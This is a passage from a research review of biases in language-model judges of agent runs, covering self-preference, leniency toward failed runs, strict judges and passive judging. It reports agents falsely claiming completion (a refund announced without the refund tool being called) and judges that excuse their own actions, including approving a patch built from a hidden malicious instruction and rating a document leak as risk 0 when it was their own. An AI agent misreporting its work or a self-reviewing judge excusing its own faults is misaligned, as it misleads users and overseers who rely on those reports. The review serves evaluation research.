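Subtracting the baseline corrects for a judge's inconsistency, but it doesn't remove general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The formula counts each pair of outside answers twice, with each answer as the target once, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5's baseline of 42.2%, for example, means that it was consistent on about 84% of these pairs. A judge that likes bullet points and also writes them will pick its own answers more often, but its baseline will stay the same because one answer or the other wins every consistent pair. The score therefore shows that a judge favours its own answers without showing why.

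The equal-quality label is also approximate. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when rating the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point threshold. When experts grouped a deliberately difficult set of answers by quality, their groups matched the equal or unequal label for 79.8% of pairs. Yang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both tried to avoid trusted raters related to the models under test, but both included a Google Gemini model among the raters when testing Google's Gemma models.

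To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had judges pick the better answer separately on each of the five qualities and then took a majority vote. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average across four judges with large positive scores. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, while the other three judges' bias fell by less than 20% on average. Even with that reduction, LongCat would still favour itself by about 9 points. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

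### Judges that underrate themselves

Other judges besides Claude Sonnet 4.5 have had negative scores. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer a set of difficult prompts and judge one another's answers in pairs. They converted each judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses as in chess, and compared the rating each judge gave itself with the average rating it received from the others. GPT-4o rated itself 38% below that average, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% above it. On a second set of 100 prompts, these differences ranged from −21% to +56%. Marking down every self-rating by a fixed amount would therefore make judges like GPT-4o less accurate.

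UDA, introduced in August 2025, is a method for correcting these differences without human labels. A small neural network adjusts how much each verdict changes the ratings, based on how similar each answer is to what the judge itself would have written. Zhang and colleagues train the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges. On the second set of prompts, this narrowed the range of self-ratings to between −15% and +4%. The training rewards agreement, so some narrowing is expected. The judges' average correlation with human rankings also rose from 0.65 to 0.81, which is better evidence that the method works.

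The average of several judges has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues' gold panel. GPT-4o may have underrated itself, or the other judges may have overrated it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the average will include that bias and UDA may reinforce it.

### Possible causes

An early explanation for self-preference was that models recognise their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this on summaries and found a roughly linear relationship between how well models identified their own text and how strongly they favoured it. This correlation can't show that recognition causes the preference, and their measure did not separate a model's preference for its own summaries from a preference for better ones.

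Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a simpler explanation the same year. They found that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning wording they find predictable. A model's own output is predictable to it almost by definition, so it could favour that output without recognising it as its own. This would also explain preference within a family, because related models tend to write alike. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has judges score only other models' outputs, and measures how the estimated family preference changes after controlling for how predictable the judge finds each answer's wording.

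Chen and colleagues' rewriting experiment also suggests that style contributes to self-preference. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style. The DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70-billion-parameter version. If the rewriting left the content intact, as their checks suggest, wording accounts for more than half of the original scores.

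Shared training data may partly explain why a style is familiar to a judge, so this explanation overlaps with the previous one. Chen and colleagues found that training two different kinds of model on the same data reduced self-preference in both. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, looked for family effects among 12 models that wrote and scored image captions. After adjusting for each judge's severity and each writer's quality, they found that all 12 rated their own captions more favourably than the other judges did. Models in some families also favoured one another. Koyama and colleagues presume that this comes from reused components and overlapping training data, but they did not test this by varying either one.

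A label that names the author can shift scores even when the judge's own writing is absent. Chae and colleagues tested this in August 2026. Ten models each chose 20 story elements, such as events and character traits, from a fixed list of 200. Each model did this 30 times and then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7. Every selection drew on the same set of prewritten sentences, so none carried a model's style.

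Chae and colleagues first hid which model had made each selection. Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average, Kimi K2.6 by 1.09 points, but most other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. The researchers then controlled for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each judge scored, and left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Individual judges still varied considerably, so the near-zero average doesn't rule out self-preference in some of them.

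For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally. They showed the judge each selection under both labels, as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Scores averaged 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label, while the true author made a difference of only 0.02 points. Six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the increase was reliable, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease was.

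The effect was smaller and less uniform for research proposals, which Chae and colleagues had another model rewrite in a common style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

Chae and colleagues take the blind result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model had recognisable habits of selection but did not favour its own choices. But Wataoka and colleagues' explanation concerns predictable wording, which this task held constant. The experiment shows that a label is enough to create a bias, but it doesn't rule out a separate effect of style on judges that read ordinary replies or traces.

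### Evidence from agent runs

There is little direct evidence about self-preference in agents. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) notes that the established studies of self-preference measure verdicts on fixed pairs of answers. Agents can differ because the same model may act and then immediately assess what it did. For example, a developer might ask an agent at the end of a refund conversation whether it followed the procedure.

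Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied this situation with ten models. In their main coding test, a model wrote a patch for a software bug and then rated whether the patch was correct. The researchers compared three formats:

- **Fresh context:** the patch appears in a new conversation, as part of the user's message.
- **Previous turn:** the patch appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
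- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and the rating in one response.

The software's own tests determined whether each patch worked. Khullar and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. It was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Ratings of broken patches rose more than ratings of working ones, so the model became worse at telling them apart.

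The effect can be larger than these averages. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve a patch written by following a malicious instruction hidden in the code when the patch appeared as its own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help.

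The effect was much weaker when another model had written the patch. AUROC then stayed at 0.99, even in the formats that presented the patch as the judge's own. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on stored examples from other models would therefore miss the problem. The bias is easy to remedy by copying the trace into a new conversation and asking for the verdict there. However, Khullar and colleagues tested only short interactions, not long runs with many turns.

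They also found that stating who wrote a patch made little difference. The effect was closer in size to that in the label experiment than the seemingly contradictory conclusions suggest. Stated authorship typically changed average scores by less than 0.5 points on a 10-point scale, or 5% of the range, while Chae and colleagues found a difference of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 7% of the range. The tasks also differed, since security flaws in code leave less room for opinion than the appeal of a story. Both results support hiding the agent's name, but an agent that reviews its own work in the same conversation will still see the conversation's structure.

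Tests of family preference have come closer to using full traces. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested 25 configurations of models from six developers as agents serving simulated retail and airline customers. Four judges read the complete transcripts, including the tool calls. GPT-5.5 generally scored agents about 0.8 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8 did on a seven-point scale, but the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for all other agents. A similar comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 as judges found a difference of 0.67 points.

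This comparison controls for how harsh each judge is overall, but it doesn't show which judge is wrong. Opus may have overrated Claude agents, GPT-5.5 may have underrated them, or GPT-5.5 may have overrated the OpenAI agents, which were among the "others". The benchmark also checks whether each task succeeded, mostly by inspecting a database. A more direct test would use those results to compare how often each judge passes failed runs from its own model family and from other families.

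*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) also found self-preference in conversations where agents handled customer complaints. After adjustment for how each of the four judges used the rating scale, every judge gave its largest advantage to its own model family. GPT-5's preference was the smallest, but all four preferences were statistically significant. They are measured relative to the other judges, so they don't show how far any judge's ratings were from the truth. *Counsel* (2026) compares how often judges criticise steps taken by agents from their own family and from others. A lower rate for their own family would not necessarily show self-preference, because those agents may have made fewer mistakes.

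### Judges from another family

The usual remedy is a judge from a different model family than the agent's. This prevents a model from grading its own actions and should reduce the advantage of a familiar style. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend an outside judge when setting a pass mark, because a family preference of 0.75 points could let a poor agent pass. The preference did not change the overall ranking of agents in their data, though it can matter more between agents with similar scores.

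When an evaluator compares agents from many developers, a judge from any of those developers will be related to some of the agents. An outside judge may also be less accurate. Bodhwani and colleagues looked at pairs of agents whose verified success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the less successful agent in 31% of these pairs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 39%. This difference is uncertain because there were only 87 pairs and many of the agents were built on the same models, but it gives no reason to assume that an outside judge is better.

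A judge can also make the same mistakes as an agent when the two come from different developers. Suppose the refund policy allows returns within 30 days of delivery, but the agent counts from the order date and wrongly refuses a refund. A judge from another model family that misreads the policy in the same way will pass the run. This error doesn't come from favouring the agent, so an evaluator who checked only for self-preference would miss it.

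Several studies suggest that shared mistakes are common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared typed decision models with ordinary language models and found that their errors were correlated across developers and across the two types. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model, Jev, made with high confidence. The correlation remained when each developer's more capable model was used. Possible causes include shared training data, unclear rubrics and disagreement among the human raters, but the paper's data can't separate them.

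Adding more judges helps less than it should because their errors are correlated. If nine judges were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best single member. Because their errors were correlated, the nine judges provided about as much independent information as two.

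The same thing happened with agent traces. Bodhwani and colleagues averaged the scores of two Claude and two GPT judges, and the average picked the less successful agent in 27 of the 87 close pairs, as many as the best single judge. The judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. These studies measure the errors that judges share with one another. The choice of an outside judge also depends on the errors it shares with the agent, and there is less direct evidence about those. Of the alternatives that Bodhwani and colleagues tried on close pairs, only letting the judge abstain when the difference in scores was small enough to be noise reduced the error rate. The judge was then wrong on 14.8% of the pairs it did rank.

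## Leniency, or passing failed runs

A judge is lenient if its success recall is well above its failure recall. For example, a judge that passes 95 of 100 correct refund runs but rejects only 60 of 100 faulty ones is lenient, with a gap of 35 percentage points. A judge that gets 80 right in each group is inaccurate but not lenient, and one that passes 60 correct runs and rejects 95 faulty ones is strict.

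Leniency matters most for false successes, which are failed runs in which the agent claims in its final message to have completed the task. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way without having called the refund tool. Neither the customer nor the developer can tell from the message that the run failed, so catching such runs is one of the main reasons to use a judge.

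### Patterns that resemble leniency

A low pass mark can produce the same gap between the two recalls. Suppose a judge scores runs from 0 to 10 and the developer passes any run that scores 4 or more. Many faulty runs will pass, but raising the mark to 7 may catch most of them. The judge itself is the problem if it gives faulty runs the same high scores as correct ones, because then no pass mark can separate the two groups.

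Like accuracy, the number of errors of each kind depends on the mix of runs. A judge that correctly labels 90% of failed runs and 90% of successful runs isn't lenient, but on 900 failed runs and 100 successful ones, it would wrongly pass 90 and wrongly reject 10. On a set with few failures, it would wrongly reject more runs than it wrongly passed. Error counts can therefore show leniency only when reported with the numbers of successful and failed runs.

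Leniency extends to every agent's runs, unlike self-preference. A Claude judge that passes 40% of failed runs by Claude agents and 40% of equally obvious failures by other agents is lenient but shows no self-preference.

### A model of a judge that guesses

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, a study of judges of single answers, describe leniency with two probabilities. The judge reaches the right verdict by proper assessment with probability Pc. Otherwise it guesses, and says "correct" with probability P+. A guess can also turn out to be right, so the two recalls are:

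- success recall = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P+
- failure recall = Pc + (1 − Pc) × (1 − P+)

A judge with Pc = 0.70 and P+ = 0.87 assesses 70% of items correctly and guesses "success" on 87% of the rest. On successful items, guessing adds 0.30 × 0.87 = 26.1 percentage points, for a success recall of about 96%. On failed items, guessing adds only 0.30 × 0.13 = 3.9 points, for a failure recall of about 74%. The judge assesses both kinds of item equally well, so the 22-point gap comes entirely from its tendency to guess "success".

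An evaluator can also calculate Pc and P+ from the two recalls. Pc is their sum minus one, the same factor by which a judge shrinks the measured difference between two models. P+ is then (1 − failure recall) / (1 − Pc). The gap between the recalls equals (1 − Pc) × (2P+ − 1), so it depends on both how often the judge guesses and how it guesses. If harder items lowered Pc from 0.70 to 0.20 and P+ stayed at 0.87, the gap would grow from 22 points to 59.

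Any pair of recalls yields a value for Pc and a value for P+, so a good fit doesn't confirm the model. The model assumes that the judge is equally good at assessing failures and successes. A convincing false success breaks this assumption, because a judge can be confidently wrong about it without guessing. P+ is best read as a summary of whether a judge's errors lean towards passing failed runs or failing successful ones, after allowing for the mix of successes and failures.

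### Feedback on student programs

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, October 2025) reported much lower failure recalls, but it studied feedback on student code rather than agent traces. Fourteen language models each read 366 faulty Python programs from high-school assignments and wrote comments to help the students fix them. The same models then labelled every comment as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, either because the advice was wrong or because it referred to code that did not exist.

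Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but less than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge that recognised 96% of the valid comments and 25% of the invalid ones would be about 91% accurate on this set, slightly below the 92.5% of a judge that called everything valid. By Thakur and colleagues' formulas, it would assess only 21% of comments properly and call about 95% of the rest valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%.

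Taking a majority vote, which required at least 8 of the 14 judges to call a comment valid, didn't help. The panel's failure recall was 19.2%. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if any four judges call it invalid. This raised failure recall to 30.9% and kept success recall at 95.5%. It also gave better estimates of how often each model's comments were valid. Its largest error across the six models was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote after the researchers repaired missing labels. Without those repairs, the majority vote was off by as much as 14.8 points, because a missing label counted against a comment.

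A veto can't catch an error that every judge misses, and all 14 judges accepted about a quarter of the invalid comments. Lowering the threshold to one vote would have caught most of the others, but it could also have rejected up to 42% of the valid comments, since all 14 judges approved only about 58% of them. Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of four votes by checking the results against human labels. A developer without such labels wouldn't know where to set the threshold.

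Their other remedy corrects the overall pass rate and leaves the individual verdicts alone. If g is the true share of valid comments, a judge will approve a share P:

P = g × success recall + (1 − g) × (1 − failure recall)

Suppose 90% of a model's comments are valid, and the judge's recall is 96% on valid comments and 25% on invalid ones. The judge will then approve 96% of the valid comments and 75% of the invalid ones, which is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 75% = 93.9% of the total. An evaluator who knows both recalls can work backward from this approval rate to the 90%. Jain and colleagues do this for all 14 models and all 14 judges at once, using a regression to find the values that best match the observed approval rates and the available human labels.

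With no human labels, the regression's largest error averaged 15.8 points. With labels for one model's comments, it matched the best voting rule, and with labels for five models, the error fell to 1.2 points. But calibrating on five of the six labelled models leaves only one for testing, so the 1.2 points are an average of single errors, not of the largest error across several models.

The correction assumes that a judge's recalls are the same for every model. When the recalls are this poor, even small differences between models matter. If the judge in the example caught 35% of the new model's invalid comments instead of 25%, it would approve 92.9% of all comments, and the correction would estimate that 85% of the comments are valid instead of 90%.

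### Agreement bias in agent traces

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, July 2025) found a similar gap on agent traces and called it agreement bias. The traces came from about 1,300 tasks, most in VisualWebArena (a set of simulated websites) and the rest in OSWorld (a simulated desktop computer). The agents succeeded on 47% of the web tasks and 22% of the desktop tasks. Each judge received the full sequence of screenshots and actions and labelled the run a success, a partial success or a failure. Only "success" counted as a pass.

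Programs checked the result of each run to supply the ground truth. A program that rejects valid runs makes a fair judge look lenient, so Andrade and colleagues first repaired the programs for the web tasks. On a separate set of traces with human labels, the original programs passed only 58% of the successful runs. The repaired ones passed 92% and rejected every failed run.

All 14 judge configurations had higher success recall than failure recall. The table shows six of them, with results for both sets of tasks combined. The last two columns show the effect of the two-step remedy described below.

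| Judge | Success recall | Failure recall | Success recall, two steps | Failure recall, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 34% | 90% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 40% | 92% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 44% | 89% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

Judges from other model families showed the same gap, so self-preference can't explain it. A low pass mark doesn't explain it either. When Andrade and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a confidence score on the web tasks, it gave 74% of the runs at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recalibrating the scores on 605 labelled traces and choosing the best pass mark raised failure recall only from 37% to 40%, because many successful and failed runs had the same score.

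Several common remedies also did little. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a failure recall of 47% when prompted to reason step by step, 48% when the majority of eight verdicts was used, and 44% when it could search the web. Removing the "partial success" label lowered failure recall to 36%, apparently because the judge then passed some failed runs that it would otherwise have given that label. Turning on the model's extended reasoning helped more, raising failure recall to 55%.

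Majority voting does not correct this leniency. If a judge rejects a particular failed run 40% of the time, most of its votes will be passes, so adding more votes makes the wrong verdict more likely. Across repeated samples, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged failed web runs correctly only 48% of the time.

Andrade and colleagues' remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judgment into two requests. In the first, the model sees the task and the opening screenshot, but not the trace, and describes how someone would normally carry out such a task. In the second, it receives the trace along with its own description and gives a verdict. For a refund run, the model would first write that an agent should check eligibility before paying, and would then read a trace in which that check was missing.

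Describing the normal procedure helped much more when the model did it in a separate request from the verdict. On the web tasks, asking for both in one response raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure recall only from 47% to 49%. Using two requests with almost the same wording raised it to 67%, and writing a prompt specially for the description raised it to 71%. Andrade and colleagues explain that a model that can already see the trace tends to describe the normal procedure in a way that fits what the agent did.

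The two-step judge is stricter and also tells good runs from bad ones more accurately. Its success recall on the web tasks fell from 90% to 84%, much less than its failure recall rose. Some of that fall reflects lenient ground-truth labels. In one case, an agent asked to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind bought the first search result without comparing prices. The ground-truth program passed the run because the item happened to be the cheapest, while the two-step judge rejected it.

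Andrade and colleagues also used the judges to supervise a web agent. Whenever the agent tried to stop, the judge either accepted the result or sent feedback. The agent succeeded on 45% of tasks with no judge, 46% with the ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step judge. The ordinary judge too often approved failed attempts instead of sending feedback.

Their results also show why Jain and colleagues' correction could fail on traces. On web runs by an agent built on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 80% on successes and 63% on failures. On runs by a stronger agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, its recall was 90% on successes and 47% on failures. The stronger agent succeeded 47% of the time, but with these recalls the judge would report a success rate of about 70%. Correcting this with the recalls measured on the GPT-4o agent would raise the estimate to 78%, further from the truth.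 An evaluator would need to measure the recalls again for each new agent.

### OSReward

The most extensive evidence on leniency comes from *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026), which tested 27 judges on 1,019 traces of agents using websites, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows computers. The agents ran on models from the Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen families, and some runs lasted 100 steps. Three people independently labelled each trace after examining every screenshot, thought and action. They agreed on 75% of the traces they labelled, and two senior reviewers discussed the rest. The final set has 440 successful runs and 579 failed ones.

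The judges saw less of each run than the human labellers did. They read the task and the agent's reasoning and actions for every step, but saw only the last five screenshots. Their prompt included a warning that the history could contain false claims of success and that the listed actions might not have worked. It also had instructions to fail any answer, even a correct one, that the agent had not checked in the environment. The human labellers followed the same rule.

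Sun and colleagues also selected a hard subset of 284 traces, mostly ones the labellers had disagreed on. Senior reviewers checked these again and corrected 18 labels. About 70% of the traces in the subset are failures, many of which look like completed tasks. The table shows the recalls for nine judges and P+, which was calculated for this report from the recalls using Thakur and colleagues' formulas.

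| Judge | Success recall | Failure recall | P+ | Hard: success recall | Hard: failure recall | Hard: P+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 0.56 | 69.8% | 69.7% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 0.60 | 66.3% | 67.7% | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 0.89 | 90.7% | 45.5% | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% | 81.8% | 0.81 | 81.4% | 50.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 0.91 | 90.7% | 17.2% | 0.90 |
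| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.00 | 98.8% | 1.5% | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 87.9% | 0.48 | 43.0% | 64.6% | 0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 0.40 | 47.7% | 64.6% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 0.22 | 30.2% | 77.3% | 0.25 |

On the full set, 18 of the 27 judges had a success recall at least 13 points above their failure recall. For seven judges, including the two most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the two recalls were within five points of each other. The remaining two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were strict.

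On the hard subset, every judge's accuracy fell by 20 to 43 points. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best accuracy, 69.7%, but a judge that rejected everything would have matched it. Qwen3-VL-30B caught only 1.5% of the hard failures. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the task required the agent to run "git status". The command never appears in the terminal, but several judges passed the run. In another false success, an agent entered a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, although the formula returned zero from visibly nonzero data.

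Sun and colleagues conclude that leniency widens on hard cases, and the gap between the recalls grew for most lenient judges. But P+ changed little, while Pc fell from 0.80 to 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.66 to 0.08 for GPT-4o. On this reading, the judges leaned towards passing about as much as before but had to guess more often. The strict judges fit the same pattern, since GPT-5.2's gap in the other direction grew from 19 points to 47. The runs in the hard subset were deliberately chosen to be misleading, so its recalls don't show how often a judge would fail in ordinary use.

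Sun and colleagues had a model sort the judges' wrong verdicts into six types, and people checked the results. Accepting an incomplete task made up about two-thirds of all errors. Overall, the judges wrongly passed three times as many runs as they wrongly rejected, and the strongest judges wrongly passed about twice as many. Part of this imbalance comes from the data, which had more failed runs (579) than successful ones (440).

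Letting the judges reason for longer improved their accuracy slightly, with smaller gains for better judges. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.9 for Qwen3.5-397B, 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.5, it rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest setting. These figures don't show whether the extra reasoning helped the judges catch more failed runs or correctly pass more successful ones.

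Voting also helped little. A majority vote of the top three judges was about one point more accurate than the best single judge, at several times the cost. The top judges tended to err on the same traces, and their verdicts agreed with a kappa of about 0.71. Mixing model families barely helped, as average agreement was 0.73 within families and 0.71 across them.

Sun and colleagues add that for 99% of the traces, at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict, which they take as a sign that better ways of combining verdicts could help. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if one judge passed everything and another rejected everything, one of them would always be right. The pool contained some judges that passed almost everything and others that were strict.

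### Whether judges believe the agent's own account

Sun and colleagues attribute leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's narrative, its running account of what it is doing and what it has achieved. If a judge gives more weight to this text than to the screenshots, a confident closing claim can make a failed run look complete. To test how much the text matters, they reran twelve of the judges with parts of their input removed.

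Removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. With only two possible verdicts, each change either creates or corrects an error, so about 15% of verdicts must have gone from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. Removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of verdicts. By comparison, rerunning the same judge with some randomness in its output changed 6% to 9%.

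These results show that judges use the text and that much of it is helpful, but not that the text causes leniency. If it did, removing the narrative should raise failure recall, but Sun and colleagues report only accuracy and changed verdicts for this test. The 8% of verdicts that improved could have been failed runs that the judges had wrongly passed or successful runs that they had wrongly rejected.

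Even a rise in failure recall could be misleading. If a task asks for a written answer and the judge can no longer see it, the judge should reject the run. Failure recall would then rise because the judge was rejecting more runs of every kind. To rule this out, the experiment would have to report recall on both failed and successful runs.

Sun and colleagues also found evidence that the agent's text often helps judges catch failures. On the hard subset, judges spotted mistakes in planning and reasoning, which show up in the text, more easily than mistakes in reading the screen. Annotators found planning or reasoning errors in 86% of all failed runs. Removing the text could therefore make judges miss more failures than it helps them catch.

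Andrade and colleagues provide a partial test from outside OSReward. Their judges saw screenshots and actions but not the agent's reasoning, and still passed many failed runs. They say the judges' input left out text written directly by the agents, but the action that ended a run could include an answer or a reason for stopping, and stopping itself suggests the agent considered the task complete. The results show that leniency doesn't depend on the agent's running commentary, but don't rule out an effect of its final claim.

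To test directly whether a claim of success sways judges, an experimenter could take failed refund runs and vary only the closing message, so that one version claims the refund went through and the other just ends the conversation. If judges rejected more of the runs with the neutral ending, the claim must have influenced them. Making the same change to successful runs would show whether the neutral ending made judges better at detecting failures or harsher on all runs.

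### Whether five screenshots are enough

The errors in OSReward may also come from the judges' narrow view. The human labellers saw every screenshot, while the judges saw only the last five. Suppose an agent works for 60 steps and damages a file at step 20. If the final screens show a different file and the agent's text doesn't mention the damage, the judge can't know about it. This report classes such an error as passivity, though it lowers failure recall just as an error of judgment does. Sun and colleagues have a category for failures that leave no trace in the final screens or the agent's closing account.

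The number of screenshots had little effect on accuracy. When five judges received between 1 and 16 of the most recent screenshots, each judge's accuracy varied by only two or three points, with no trend. But this result averages over all the traces, including short runs in which five screenshots already show much of what happened. Even 16 screenshots leave out most of a 100-step run. The published results again include accuracy but not failure recall, so gains on failed runs could have offset losses on successful ones.

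What the judge sees seems to matter more on long traces. When Sun and colleagues ran eight judges on traces from OSWorld, 88% of the judges' errors were failed runs that they passed. Beyond 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failed runs that the judges passed rose from 20% to 37%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to judging from the last five screenshots, which aren't enough to confirm that a long task is complete.

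Andrade and colleagues found the opposite on OSWorld tasks when their judges saw the whole sequence. Failure recall was 41% for runs of up to 10 steps, 49% for 11 to 20 steps, 63% for 21 to 30 steps and 89% for longer runs. Their agent often got lost in long runs, for example by opening irrelevant applications or deleting files, which made the failures easy to spot.

The contrast fits the idea that seeing only five screenshots hurts judges on long traces, but it doesn't prove it, because the two studies used different agents and judges, and a stronger agent may produce long runs that look much more convincing. Showing the same judges the same long traces, once with five screenshots and once with all of them, would separate these effects. Andrade and colleagues' results show that judges can be very lenient even with a full view, particularly on short runs. The limited view may therefore explain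 some of the errors in OSReward, but it can't be the general cause of leniency.

### Strict judges

GPT-5.2 is the clearest exception in OSReward. It rejected 92.2% of the failed runs but passed only 73.0% of the successful ones, and on the hard subset it passed fewer than a third of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 also erred toward rejecting runs on both sets. The next section describes two more cases, a strict judge in *AgentLTL* and a small model that flags every run. Other content in the prompt can also affect whether a judge errs toward passing or failing runs, as when the false expert note led a judge to fail a sound database migration.

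Sun and colleagues state that accepting incomplete tasks was every judge's most common error and made up at least 48% of each judge's mistakes. These judges' results contradict that claim. GPT-5.2's recalls imply that it wrongly rejected about 119 successful runs and wrongly passed about 45 failed ones, so wrongly passed runs of every kind were only about 27% of its errors. The claim may be true of the seven judges shown in the accompanying chart.

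A judge's strictness doesn't follow from its developer or general ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was strict, but the smaller GPT-5 nano was lenient, with recalls of 97.0% and 71.1%, and GPT-5.5 was close to balanced. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was strict, while the more accurate Claude Sonnet 4.6 was lenient. All five judges received the same prompt and the same view of the same traces.

Training can also make a judge less lenient. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 97,000 judgments that several strong judges had agreed on, then trained it further on about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes. Its failure recall rose from 59.9% to 86.0%, while its success recall fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. The first stage made the judge more accurate overall, while the second mainly raised failure recall and lowered success recall. The second stage therefore changed the judge's default verdict more than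 its ability to tell successful runs from failed ones.

Leniency is common but not universal among language-model judges. It appeared in every configuration that Andrade and colleagues tested in 2025 and in two-thirds of the judges in OSReward, where it was most severe among the smaller open models. The most accurate judges in OSReward were nearly balanced between leniency and harshness on ordinary runs. GPT-5.2 already rejects more than a quarter of successful runs, so an evaluator who assumes it is lenient and makes its prompt harsher could cause it to reject even more.

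## Passivity, or judging only what is supplied

A judge may pass a failed run because nothing in its view shows the failure. In the November 2026 version of their survey, You and colleagues define a passive judge with a formula:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the item under evaluation, C is the context that comes with it (such as a rubric or a reference answer), J is the language model, and ŷ is its verdict. A passive judge has no evidence beyond x, C and whatever the model learned in training. It can reason about this material at length, but it can't open a file, query a database or repeat one of the agent's steps before giving its verdict. Calling the model several times and taking a vote adds no new evidence.

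### Two kinds of missing evidence

Sometimes the trace contains the evidence, but the evaluator doesn't show the judge that part, as with the skipped eligibility check. Showing the judge the agent's steps fixes this.

In other cases, the trace itself lacks the evidence. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tests judges on agents that use a simulated hospital record system. The system acknowledges every order an agent submits but never saves it. The trace of a medication order therefore shows success even though the patient's record contains no order, so the judges assess only whether the proposed orders are right, not whether they took effect.

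You et al. are mainly concerned with evidence that the trace lacks, including facts that a run would not normally record, such as whether a dose matches current prescribing information. A judge may have learned the right dose in training, but its knowledge may be out of date. Showing it more of the trace wouldn't help, because someone has to look the fact up. A later section covers judges that can look facts up themselves.

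### Why a better judge doesn't help

The case against passive judges rests on two premises and a conclusion:

1. A passive judge's verdict depends only on its view, apart from any randomness in how the model generates text.
2. Some faults leave the view unchanged. If an agent skips the eligibility check but sends the same reply, a judge that reads only the request and the reply receives exactly the same text as it would for a correct run.
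3. The judge is therefore as likely to reject the correct run as the faulty one.

Let τ be the faulty run, τ₀ the correct run it was made from, and V the function that selects what the judge sees of a run. If V(τ) = V(τ₀), the judge rejects τ and τ₀ with the same probability.

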